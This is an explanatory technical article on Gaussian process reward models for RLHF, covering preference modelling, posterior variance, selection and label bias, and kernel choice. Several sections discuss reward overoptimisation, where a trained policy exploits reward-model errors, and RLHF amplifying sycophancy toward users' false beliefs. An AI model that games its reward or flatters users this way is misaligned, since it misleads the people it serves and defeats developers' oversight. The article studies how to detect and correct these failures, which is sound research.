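# Gaussian process uncertainty as a warning sign for reward models trained on biased preference data

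## What is a Gaussian process reward model, and what does its uncertainty mean?

A Gaussian process reward model is a statistical model of human preference that returns two numbers for any response an AI system might give. The first is an estimate of how good people would find the response. The second is a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is given the data. Most reward models return only the first number. The variance matters because developers train language models to score well on reward models, and this training tends to find responses on which the reward model is wrong. If the variance is large on those responses, it can serve as a warning to the developer. Whether it is large there depends partly on the data and partly on assumptions the modeler chose before seeing the data.

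### Reward models and their optimisation

A reward model is a learned function that gives a response to a prompt a score meant to track human preference. Developers rarely ask people for the scores themselves. They show an annotator a prompt with two responses and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. If two responses a and b to the same prompt have rewards r(a) and r(b), then

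P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response with a one-point lead has a 73% chance and one with a three-point lead has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers replace a pretrained language model's output layer with a "head", a small component that turns the model's internal summary of the prompt and response into a single number.

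The developer then uses the reward model's score as the target for optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the policy (the language model that writes the responses) to raise its expected score. The developer usually adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution of responses moves away from that of the reference policy (the model before optimisation). Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and instead draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one.

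Either way, the result depends on the reward model being right about the responses it scores highest. If it is wrong about them, further optimisation raises its scores while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, verbose and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results.

Choosing the response with the highest predicted reward favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose that 100 responses to a prompt are equally good. Ninety of them resemble the training comparisons, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other ten resemble nothing in the training data, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. These ten are unsupported responses, meaning that the preference data do little to determine their rewards. Best-of-100 will return one of them about 99 times in 100, and the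 reward model will overrate it by about 3 points on average. A reward model can therefore be accurate on most responses and still lead to the selection of an overrated one. A developer would like to identify the unsupported responses before optimising against the reward model.

### The Gaussian process

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a Gaussian process as a set of random variables, possibly infinite, in which every finite selection is jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the rewards of all possible responses. Write f(a) for the reward of response a, where "a" stands for the response together with its prompt. Before any data, f(a) has a bell-shaped distribution, usually centred on zero, and the rewards of any two responses have a covariance k(a, b). The function k is the kernel. It fixes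 in advance how strongly the rewards of two responses are expected to vary together. The textbook example is the squared exponential kernel,

k(a, b) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between numerical descriptions of the two responses, s² is the prior variance of each reward, and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which one observation informs another.

Suppose for the moment that annotators did hand out scores. There are n scored responses a₁, …, aₙ, and each score equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The posterior, the distribution of the rewards given the scores, is then again a Gaussian process, and for any new response a its mean and variance are

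m(a) = c(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(a) = k(a, a) − c(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(a).

In these formulas, y is the list of the n scores, and c(a) is the list of the n covariances k(a, aᵢ) between the new response and the scored ones. K is the n-by-n table of covariances k(aᵢ, aⱼ) among the scored responses, I is the identity matrix, and the superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row. The posterior mean m(a) is a weighted sum of the scores. The posterior variance v(a) is the prior variance k(a, a) minus the reduction due to the data.

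With one noise-free observation and a squared exponential kernel with s² = ℓ = 1, the second formula reduces to v = 1 − exp(−d²). The variance is 0.22 at half a length-scale from the observation, 0.63 at one length-scale, and 0.98 at two, which is nearly the prior value of 1. This rise with distance makes the variance seem like a way to detect unsupported responses.

But y does not occur in the formula for v. With a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise of fixed size, the posterior variance depends on which responses received scores and is the same whatever the scores were. An annotator who reversed every score would leave the variance unchanged everywhere. So the variance maps where the data lie, as measured by the kernel, and contains no information on whether the scores there were any good. (Scores can get in by a side door. Practitioners often tune ℓ, s² and σ² to make the observed scores as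 probable as possible, and the tuned values then depend on the scores.)

If the prior, kernel and noise model are all correct, the posterior mean is the expected true reward given the data, even for a response chosen because its posterior mean was the highest. Far from the data, the mean returns to the prior value, so the wild overestimates in the example of the 100 responses do not arise. Systematic overrating of the chosen response therefore has two possible causes. The reward model may not be such a posterior mean, as with a neural network trained to a single best fit, or it may be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions do not match the process that produced the data. In the second case, a developer who uses posterior variance as an alarm is relying on a quantity computed from the same faulty assumptions.

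### From scores to comparisons

Preference data contain choices between responses, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Call this difference g(a, b) = f(a) − f(b). Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, used the fact that subtraction is a linear operation: if f is a Gaussian process, so is g. Expanding the covariance of f(a) − f(b) with f(a′) − f(b′) gives its kernel,

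k((a, b), (a′, b′)) = k(a, a′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′) + k(b, b′).

A comparison between a and b therefore informs the comparison between a′ and b′ to the extent that a resembles a′ and b resembles b′. If a resembles b′ and b resembles a′ instead, the covariance is negative. If a and b are near-duplicates, the four terms in the covariance almost cancel, so comparing a and b gives almost no information. When a′ = a and b′ = b, the covariance becomes the prior variance of a single difference, k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b).

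As a minimal example, suppose two responses a and b to one prompt have independent rewards, each with prior variance 1, and someone measures the difference between the rewards once, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. This measurement is still idealised; yes-or-no choices come later. The updating rule for Gaussian variables covers this case exactly because it applies to any linear combination of function values observed with Gaussian noise (Garnett, 2023, *Bayesian Optimization*, chapter "Gaussian Processes").

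The difference has prior variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the measurement has variance 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The covariance between f(a) and the measurement is 1. The posterior variance of f(a) is therefore 1 − 1²/2.5 = 0.6, and the same holds for f(b). The covariance between the difference and the measurement is 2, so the posterior variance of the difference is 2 − 2²/2.5 = 0.4. Repeating the measurement divides the noise by the number of repeats:

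| Measurements of f(a) − f(b) | Variance of each reward | Covariance of the two rewards | Variance of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With unlimited data the difference is known exactly, but each reward keeps half of its prior variance. The remaining uncertainty is about the sum f(a) + f(b), whose variance is 2 in every row of the table because comparisons cannot reduce it.

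### The undetermined offset

Adding a constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, however many responses there are. Liu and colleagues describe this in terms of identifiability, saying that pairwise data determine only reward differences. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that quantifying the uncertainty of a single reward from preference data is therefore an ill-posed problem, because this constant, or offset, can differ from prompt to prompt and no amount of data settles it. The paper gives the example of an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately. If the members give a response very different scores, this may reflect real uncertainty, or the members may have converged on different offsets while agreeing about every comparison.

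A Gaussian process prior gives each reward a definite variance, but that variance is partly arbitrary. With any kernel, we can add a constant, such as 10, to the covariance of every pair of responses to the same prompt, including each response paired with itself. The four 10s cancel in the kernel on reward differences, so predictions about comparisons within a prompt don't change. But the variance of each individual reward rises by 10, and no amount of data from such comparisons removes the increase.

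This can make the variance of a single reward useless as a warning sign. In the earlier example, after unlimited comparisons between a and b, the variance of a's reward is 0.5. A third response c, which is independent of both under the prior and which no annotator has seen, has a variance of 1, twice as large. With the extra 10 in the kernel, the variances become 10.5 and 11, which are too close for a threshold between them to work in practice. The variance of the reward difference from b is 0 for a and 1.5 for c under both kernels.

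The quantity to watch is therefore the variance of a difference from a reference response b to the same prompt,

v(a) + v(b) − 2 cov(a, b),

where cov(a, b) is the posterior covariance of the two rewards. An answer drawn from the reference policy is a natural choice for b. It had better be one that the data cover well. If c were the reference, a and b would both show a variance of 1.5 and would look as unsupported as c does.

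In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for robot movements from comparisons. They set the reward of an arbitrary point to zero and built that condition into the kernel. One reference point is enough because any two movements can be compared, which leaves only one offset undetermined. Annotators of language models compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves one offset undetermined per prompt, so each prompt needs its own reference response.

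Optimisation depends on how the rewards for responses to the same prompt compare, so it doesn't need their absolute values. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses to a prompt. The policy that maximises expected reward under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change this policy, because the constant drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Xu and colleagues point out that some common reinforcement learning methods also need only the reward differences within a group of responses to the same prompt.

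### What yes-or-no labels change

Real annotators report which response they prefer, but not by how much. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) models this choice by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each response's reward and assuming that the annotator picks the response with the larger noisy reward. The probability of choosing a over b is then Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This curve is close in shape to the Bradley-Terry curve.

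Multiplying a Gaussian prior by factors of this kind gives a lopsided distribution. It is no longer Gaussian, and the exact formulas of the previous sections do not apply. Chu and Ghahramani therefore used Laplace's approximation. It first finds the rewards at which the posterior peaks, which is a convex problem, so that no other local peak can mislead the search. It then replaces the posterior by the Gaussian that is centred on the peak and has the same curvature there. The resulting variance looks familiar:

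v(a) = k(a, a) − c(a)ᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ c(a).

The only change from the regression formula is that W⁻¹ stands where σ²I stood. The matrix W collects the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the peak, and these measure how sharply each choice constrains the rewards. (Strictly, W has no inverse, because choices do not constrain the offset at all. Bıyık and colleagues use an algebraically equivalent form, with (I + WK)⁻¹W in place of (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹, which avoids the problem.)

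The labels still affect the variance through W. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison contributes a weight p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability that the annotator would choose the first response. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A comparison whose result was almost certain therefore reduces the variance roughly one twenty-fifth as much as one that could have gone either way. In Chu and Ghahramani's version, the weight also depends on whether the choice agreed with the fitted rewards, and choices that disagreed count for more.

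It is tempting to conclude that the variance now responds to the quality of the labels. The two-response example shows otherwise. Keep the prior and the noise variance of 0.5 on the difference, and let the annotator report only which response won. For so few labels one can compute the variance of the difference exactly and compare it with Laplace's approximation:

| Labels on a versus b | Exact variance of the difference | Laplace approximation |
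| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 2 |
| one | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| two that agree | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| two that conflict | 0.34 | 0.33 |

One label leaves a variance of 0.98, more than twice the 0.4 left by one measured difference. This is consistent with the remark by Bıyık and colleagues that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. Laplace's approximation understates the remaining variance by about 15% after one label and 21% after two labels that agree. An alternative, expectation propagation, fits the Gaussian factor by factor. Bıyık and colleagues describe it as more accurate but slower, and chose Laplace for speed.

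Surprisingly, in the last two rows of this small example, two conflicting labels leave much less variance than two that agree. Conflicting labels suggest that the two rewards are close together, so the posterior for their difference concentrates near zero. Two labels favoring a suggest that its reward is higher, but leave the size of the difference uncertain. High posterior variance is therefore not a sign that annotators disagreed.

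The same mathematics applies to the head of a neural reward model. If the head computes a weighted sum of the language model's features, and the weights have a Gaussian prior, then the rewards form a Gaussian process whose kernel is an inner product of features. Rasmussen and Williams prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives an example. Ordinary training first produces a single best set of weights, and Laplace's approximation then adds a posterior over a head of about 512 parameters while the rest of the network stays frozen. A developer can do this to a finished reward model without retraining it. The resulting variance reflects uncertainty only about the head, because the calculation assumes that the features are the right ones.

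### Scarce data and disagreement

An annotator's choice between two responses can be hard to predict for two reasons. The data may contain little information about the responses, which is called epistemic uncertainty and can be reduced by collecting more comparisons. People may also disagree about which response is better, and more comparisons would only measure this aleatoric uncertainty more precisely. The posterior variance of the reward difference measures epistemic uncertainty.

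A predicted probability mixes the two. In Chu and Ghahramani's model, the probability that an annotator will choose a over b is

Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(2σ² + variance of the difference)),

and the noise and the posterior variance stand side by side under the root. A forecast of 50% may describe two responses that annotators have compared a thousand times and found equal. It may as easily describe two that nobody has looked at.

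Houlsby and colleagues distinguish these cases to decide which comparisons to collect next. They score a candidate comparison by the total uncertainty about the label, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward difference were known. For a pair with a 50% forecast and noise of variance 1 on the reward difference, their formula gives about 0.005 bits when the posterior variance of the difference is 0.01, and about 0.54 bits when it is 4. In their toy example, a rule based only on total uncertainty kept sampling an uninformative region. Xu and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to a slower, stronger AI judge. They send those with high epistemic uncertainty, and expect little gain from sending those where the difficulty lies in human preference itself.

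Some reward models have a different variance that is easy to confuse with the posterior variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) follows a model of judgement that Thurstone proposed in 1927 and fits a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response. The standard deviation describes the spread of human preferences about the response, so it rightly does not shrink to zero as the data grow. On an unsupported response, it is an extrapolation like the mean, so a low value there does not show that the mean is reliable.

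Posterior variance can also be close to zero while people disagree sharply. Liu and colleagues observe that the standard model assumes one preference mechanism for all annotators, and that ignoring the differences between them can bias the estimated reward. If half of the annotators strongly prefer long answers and the other half strongly prefer short ones, with enough data the model will estimate, with low variance, that long and short answers have nearly equal reward, which matches neither group's preferences.

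Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, object to a more basic assumption, that a single score can rank everything. They generalise Chu and Ghahramani's model so that it can represent cycles, in which people may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The ordinary model cannot represent cycles, so it treats the three choices much as it treats conflicting labels, as evidence that the rewards are close together, and its variance falls. The variance also does not rise if annotators all share the same mistaken taste, which is one form of label bias.

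We can reasonably expect the posterior variance to reflect the first kind of uncertainty accurately. For a Gaussian posterior, the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean should contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, and the intervals are calibrated when coverage matches the stated level. Calibration is hard to check with preference data because nobody observes a true reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that come with confidence bounds, defines calibration in terms of the true preference probabilities, which one could in principle estimate from repeated choices.

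An interval for the difference between two rewards has to use their covariance. In the worked example above, each reward has a 95% interval of ±1.52 around its mean after one measurement. Adding the two half-widths gives ±3.04 for the difference, but the correct figure is ±1.24.

The second is that coverage is an average over all the responses. If the intervals contain the truth for all ninety familiar responses in the earlier set of 100 and for five of the ten unfamiliar ones, coverage is exactly 95%. A developer who checked calibration on the whole set would find nothing wrong, but best-of-100 would still pick its winner from the ten unfamiliar ones.

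## Which biases in preference data raise the uncertainty, and which leave it low?

Preference data can be biased because of which responses annotators see, or because of how annotators judge them. To find out whether posterior variance reacts to either problem, we need a posterior that includes a term for the selection of the data. Write f for the reward function, X for the responses that entered the data, and y for the labels. Bayes' rule gives

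p(f | X, y) ∝ p(f) · p(y | f, X) · p(X | f).

The first factor is the prior and the second is the probability of the labels. The third, the selection term, is the probability that these responses would enter the data if f were the true reward function. The usual formula for the posterior variance omits the selection term. Leaving it out is harmless if it has the same value for every f.

### Selection by recorded information

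Posterior variance can detect selection bias that depends only on visible features of a response. Suppose a developer collects comparisons only for short answers in English. The chance that a response enters the data then depends on its length and language, not on the unknown reward f. The selection term is therefore constant in f and cancels, so the usual posterior is valid. Its variance stays high for long answers and for answers in other languages, provided the kernel treats them as different from short English ones.

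In *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009) simulated a similar situation on a map, using a Gaussian process to predict the value near the centre of a square from 100 measurements. When the measuring points clustered for reasons unrelated to the measured quantity, the predictions had no detectable bias up or down. But the gaps between clusters made them less accurate, with a typical error of about 0.84, against 0.38 for points scattered at random.

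Developers often collect data in rounds and let the early labels decide what to compare next. With two rounds, the probability of the data given f is

p(x₁) · p(y₁ | f, x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · p(y₂ | f, x₂).

The choice of x₂ depends on f through y₁, but its factor, p(x₂ | x₁, y₁), does not contain f, so it cancels too. This applies when a rule requests the most informative comparison, and when the developer samples a second round of responses from a policy trained on the first round.

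A plain average does not have this protection. Suppose a reward has prior mean 0 and variance 1, each score has noise variance 1, and the developer requests a second score only if the first is positive. When noise pushes the first score below 0, no second score corrects it, so the average score is too low by 0.14 in expectation. The posterior mean is right on average because it shrinks a single score toward 0 more strongly than it shrinks the average of two.

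The cancellation holds only if the developer keeps everything that influenced the selection. If the developer discards the first round, y₁ is missing, and the choice of x₂ carries information about f that the model ignores. The same happens if an employee picks the responses by personal taste and nobody records the reasons.

### Selection by the reward itself

In preferential sampling, the chance of entering the data depends on the unknown reward. Diggle and colleagues model this with a Gaussian process f and sampling points that fall independently, given f, with density

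λ(x) = exp(α + β f(x)).

Here α sets the overall number of points and β sets the strength of the preference. If β is zero, sampling ignores f. If β is positive, points concentrate where f is high. The selection term is

p(X | f) ∝ exp(−∫ λ(x) dx) · ∏ λ(xᵢ).

The product runs over the sampled points and, for positive β, favours functions that are high there. The integral runs over the whole region and penalises functions that are high where there are no samples. An area without samples is therefore evidence that f is low there, which the usual formula leaves out.

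For example, take a kind of response whose reward has prior mean 0 and variance 1. Let β be 1, and suppose we would expect three examples in the data if the reward were 0, but there are none. With the selection term, the reward has posterior mean −1.17 and variance 0.49. Without it, the mean stays at 0 and the variance at 1. This usual variance is high, so it marks the response as unsupported. But the usual mean is too high, and other gaps in the data will have errors in the same direction. The expected squared error of the usual mean is 1.86, nearly twice the usual variance.

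(The corrected posterior is not Gaussian. Diggle and colleagues remark that it stays Gaussian when the parameters are known, but this does not follow from their own factorisation. With a bounded function in place of the exponential, da Silva and Gamerman (2022), in *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling*, derived a skew-normal distribution for f given the other unknowns.)

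In the simulation on the square, preferential sampling with β = 2 made the usual prediction too high by about 1, in a field with a standard deviation of 1.2. Much of this error comes from estimating the overall mean using samples from places where f is high. *Accounting for preferential sampling in species distribution models* reports a similar pattern in simulated species surveys, in which the uncorrected model did worst where the species was rare.

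Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved a more reassuring result in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*. In a generalised version of the same model, ordinary least squares still recovers the effects of observed features, and only the intercept is biased. I think it would be a mistake to conclude from this that preference data are safe, even though intercepts cancel in comparisons.

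If annotators compare only good responses with one another, the data don't show that these are better than the responses nobody saw. The model will predict a difference near zero between a sampled response and an unsampled one, even though the sampled one is probably better. The missing intercept therefore affects the difference that matters for optimisation.

*Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data* (Kim, Calhoun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of a correction. It uses temperatures from about 10,000 citizen weather stations in North Carolina. Residents of richer, cooler neighbourhoods install more stations, so an ordinary Gaussian process underestimates heat elsewhere. The joint correction models both temperature and the number of stations per resident with a single Gaussian process. A two-stage alternative first estimates station density, then uses it as an input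 to a second Gaussian process. The table shows average correlations with an independent heat-mapping campaign in four cities.

| Time of day | Sparse Gaussian process | With joint correction | Standard Gaussian process | With two-stage correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Afternoon | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Evening | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

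The joint correction helped considerably in the afternoon but hurt in the morning, when the correlation in Charlotte's census tracts fell from 0.65 to −0.23. Kim and colleagues write that the corrected model approaches the ordinary one when station density depends only weakly on temperature. They consider the dependence weak in the morning, which does not fit the large drop in correlation. The test also covers only the predicted temperatures, not their variances, and the campaign's maps are themselves model predictions based on measurements along set routes.

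The counterpart in preference data would be a user who gives feedback mainly on answers they like. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study logs in which a copied answer means that the user both liked it and bothered to copy it. An answer that nobody copied may be bad, or it may come from a casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model trained on users' "love" reactions sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one. These studies do not test whether a correction designed for weather stations would work on such data.

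Developers can also create preferential sampling when they clean their data. Suppose two annotators judge each pair, and the developer drops every pair on which they disagree. If the first response's reward is higher by r, the Bradley-Terry odds that one annotator chooses it are exp(r). Among the remaining pairs, the odds that both chose it are exp(2r). A model fitted to these pairs will therefore double every reward difference, and with enough pairs its variance will be close to zero. The ranking of responses stays the same, but a policy trained on these rewards will change as if the KL penalty were half as strong. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the pairs on which annotators disagree.

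### Labels that share an error

Label bias can distort the learned reward even when the selection is harmless. Suppose each label equals f(xᵢ) + b(xᵢ) plus noise, where b is the annotators' systematic error, and the model is fitted as if b were zero. The selection term cancels, so the posterior is proportional to p(f) times the probability of the labels under that false assumption. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on f + b instead of f.

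Suppose a response has a true reward of 0, measured relative to a reference response to the same prompt. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Annotators supply 99 scores with noise variance 1, all shifted upwards by 0.5. The reciprocals of the variances add up to 1 + 99 = 100, so the posterior variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The posterior mean is 99 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.495 on average. The 95% interval around that mean runs from about 0.30 to 0.69, and the true reward is about five standard deviations below the mean.

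A modeller could instead treat the shift as a second unknown, common to all the labels, with a prior variance of, say, 0.25:

| Number of labels | Assumption about the shift | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | none | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 99 | none | 0.495 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 999 | none | 0.50 | 0.03 | 15.8 |
| 99 | unknown | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
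| 999 | unknown | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

A model that ignores the shift becomes more confident in the wrong answer as it gets more labels. Allowing for the shift makes the uncertainty accurate, but another 900 labels then barely reduce it. The figure of 0.25 must also come from a source other than these labels.

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, is a real example of a bias that would leave the uncertainty low. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, and divides the responses to a prompt containing a false belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each type, can raise the reward of one group relative to the other. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get the higher average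 reward exactly when the log-odds of choosing them in mixed pairs are positive on average. This gap remains even with unlimited data, and a Gaussian process trained on the same comparisons would reproduce it with a variance near zero.

Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on these prompts as n grew, and reduced it on the others. Some of these higher scores may come from reward models that cannot identify the correct answer, so the percentage does not measure label bias alone.

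Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each response in human preference data validated the user. In HH-RLHF, which contains crowdworkers' choices, people preferred the more validating response 10.6 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers, the margin was 8.6 points.

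The margin was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This suggests that the bias depends on the annotators, the instructions and the topic, rather than on a general human taste for flattery.

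A bias toward longer answers may also leave the uncertainty low. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule preferring longer answers reproduces 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena. If length had no bearing on quality but longer answers won 57.1% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model would give them a spurious reward advantage of 0.29, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons.

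### What the repairs assume

A developer who models the selection must specify how it depends on the reward. Lu and colleagues tested what happens when that specification is wrong. A method based on the model of Diggle and colleagues estimated a true length-scale of 0.1 almost perfectly when the simulated selection had the assumed form. When the selection had a more general form, the estimate fell to 0.078, further from the true value than the 0.092 from a method that ignored selection. The misspecified correction still removed most of the error in the mean.

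The strength of the preference, β, is also hard to learn from one selected dataset. Diggle and colleagues studied lead pollution in Galicia, Spain, using a selectively sampled survey from 1997 and a near-regular grid survey from 2000. The two surveys together gave a usable estimate of β, but with the 1997 data alone the likelihood was nearly flat in β. For preference data, the equivalent of the second survey would be a set of comparisons between randomly drawn responses. The developer would also need a record of the responses that could have entered the data but did not, because the integral in the selection term runs over them.

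The correction by Wang and colleagues estimates both the probability that a user likes a response and the probability that the user acts on it. They prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimates of who liked what are correct. The logs alone are not enough to check those estimates. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 30% and copy all of those, or like 60% and copy half of those. The paper's experiments simulated the selection on existing datasets, so they do not show how well the method distinguishes these explanations in real logs.

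Auditing the labels requires a standard that is better than the labels. The shifted scores in the example agree with one another, so agreement between annotators is not enough. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual approach assumes a stable preference and treats disagreement as noise that more labels would average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) casts doubt on that stability, finding that the typical annotator in two widely used datasets routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently.

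An audit for sycophancy must establish which claims are false and which responses endorse them. This seems feasible, at least for the biases someone thinks to look for, since the automated grader of Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and reweighting the data separately by the validity and content of users' claims. Shapira and colleagues show that counting wins can mislead, because a few very lopsided comparisons can dominate the average log-odds. The learned reward can then favour correction even when annotators favour agreement in most mixed pairs.

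Once an audit finds a bias, the developer can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. This penalty requires an agreement detector that stays accurate as the policy learns to exploit its mistakes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from named behaviours and forbids positive weights on undesirable ones. Without that constraint, the weight on sycophancy was positive even though the labels followed a constitution that discourages it. Removing the bias from a trained network is less dependable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to delete the internal direction associated with agreement. In one reward model, the rate of giving in to a user's wrong answer fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one benchmark. In another model, tested on a different benchmark, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

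The natural way to fill gaps in the data is to collect targeted comparisons. The developer can choose them by posterior variance without introducing a new bias, because this choice depends only on recorded information. If the existing data are preferentially sampled, the best choice may change. *Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling* (Ferreira and Gamerman, 2015) found in simulations that modelling the selection substantially changed where the next measurement should go.

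For label bias, new comparisons help only if they come from annotators who do not share the error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, which would be a reason to use independent annotators. In the shifted-label example, suppose the developer adds ten scores from experts with no shift. If the model pools them with the other 99, the posterior mean falls only to 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the model instead includes an unknown shift for the original annotators and none for the experts, the mean falls to 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the true value is well inside the interval. But a rule that requests labels where the variance is highest would probably not select those ten scores, because the original model's variance there is only 0.01.

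## How does the kernel decide which responses count as familiar?

Posterior variance depends on how close a response is to the data, as measured by the kernel. A response counts as familiar if the kernel gives it high covariance with the data, even if a reader would find it strange. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) write in the chapter on covariance functions in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that the covariance function "defines nearness or similarity".

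The same response can look familiar or unfamiliar depending on the length-scale, even if the data stay the same. In the first section's example, with one noise-free observation and a length-scale of 1, a response at distance 1 had a variance of 0.63. A length-scale of 3 lowers this to 0.11, and a length-scale of 0.3 raises it to 1.00.

### Smoothness

Suppose D numerical features x = (x₁, …, x_D) describe each response, for example its length, reading level and number of factual errors. The squared exponential kernel depends only on the distance d between two such lists of features. Broderick describes it in *Gaussian Processes for Regression* as very commonly used. The kernel assumes that reward is an extremely smooth function of the features, with derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams report the statistician Michael Stein's argument that such smoothness is unrealistic for many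 physical processes. It may be unrealistic for rewards too, since changing one word can make a correct answer wrong.

The Matérn kernels, which Stein recommends instead, have an extra parameter ν that sets the smoothness. Three cases have simple formulas:

ν = 1/2: k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d/ℓ)

ν = 3/2: k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

ν = 5/2: k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

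The reward is continuous but not differentiable with ν = 1/2, once differentiable with ν = 3/2, and twice differentiable with ν = 5/2. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. The table shows the variance at several distances from a single noise-free observation, with s² = ℓ = 1.

| Distance | Matérn 1/2 | Matérn 3/2 | Matérn 5/2 | Squared exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
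| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All four kernels give the same warning two length-scales away from the data. They differ close to the data, where only a rough kernel allows for sudden changes in reward.

The difference between the kernels grows when there are several observations in a row. Suppose there are noise-free observations at −1, −0.5 and 0 along one feature, and the model predicts the reward of a response at 0.5. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, only the nearest observation matters, and the variance stays at 0.63. Under the squared exponential kernel, the three observations together constrain the slope and curvature of the reward, and the variance falls from 0.22 with only the nearest observation to 0.05 with all three. The squared exponential kernel therefore extends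 the trend past the edge of the data with low variance. This matters for a warning sign because optimisation pushes responses past that edge.

### A separate length-scale for each feature

A difference of one reading level may matter much less than one factual error. To allow for this, a modeller can give each feature its own length-scale:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²).

A long ℓᵢ means that the reward hardly changes with feature i. As ℓᵢ goes to infinity, the feature drops out of the kernel, so a response with an extreme value of that feature counts as no less familiar than one with an ordinary value.

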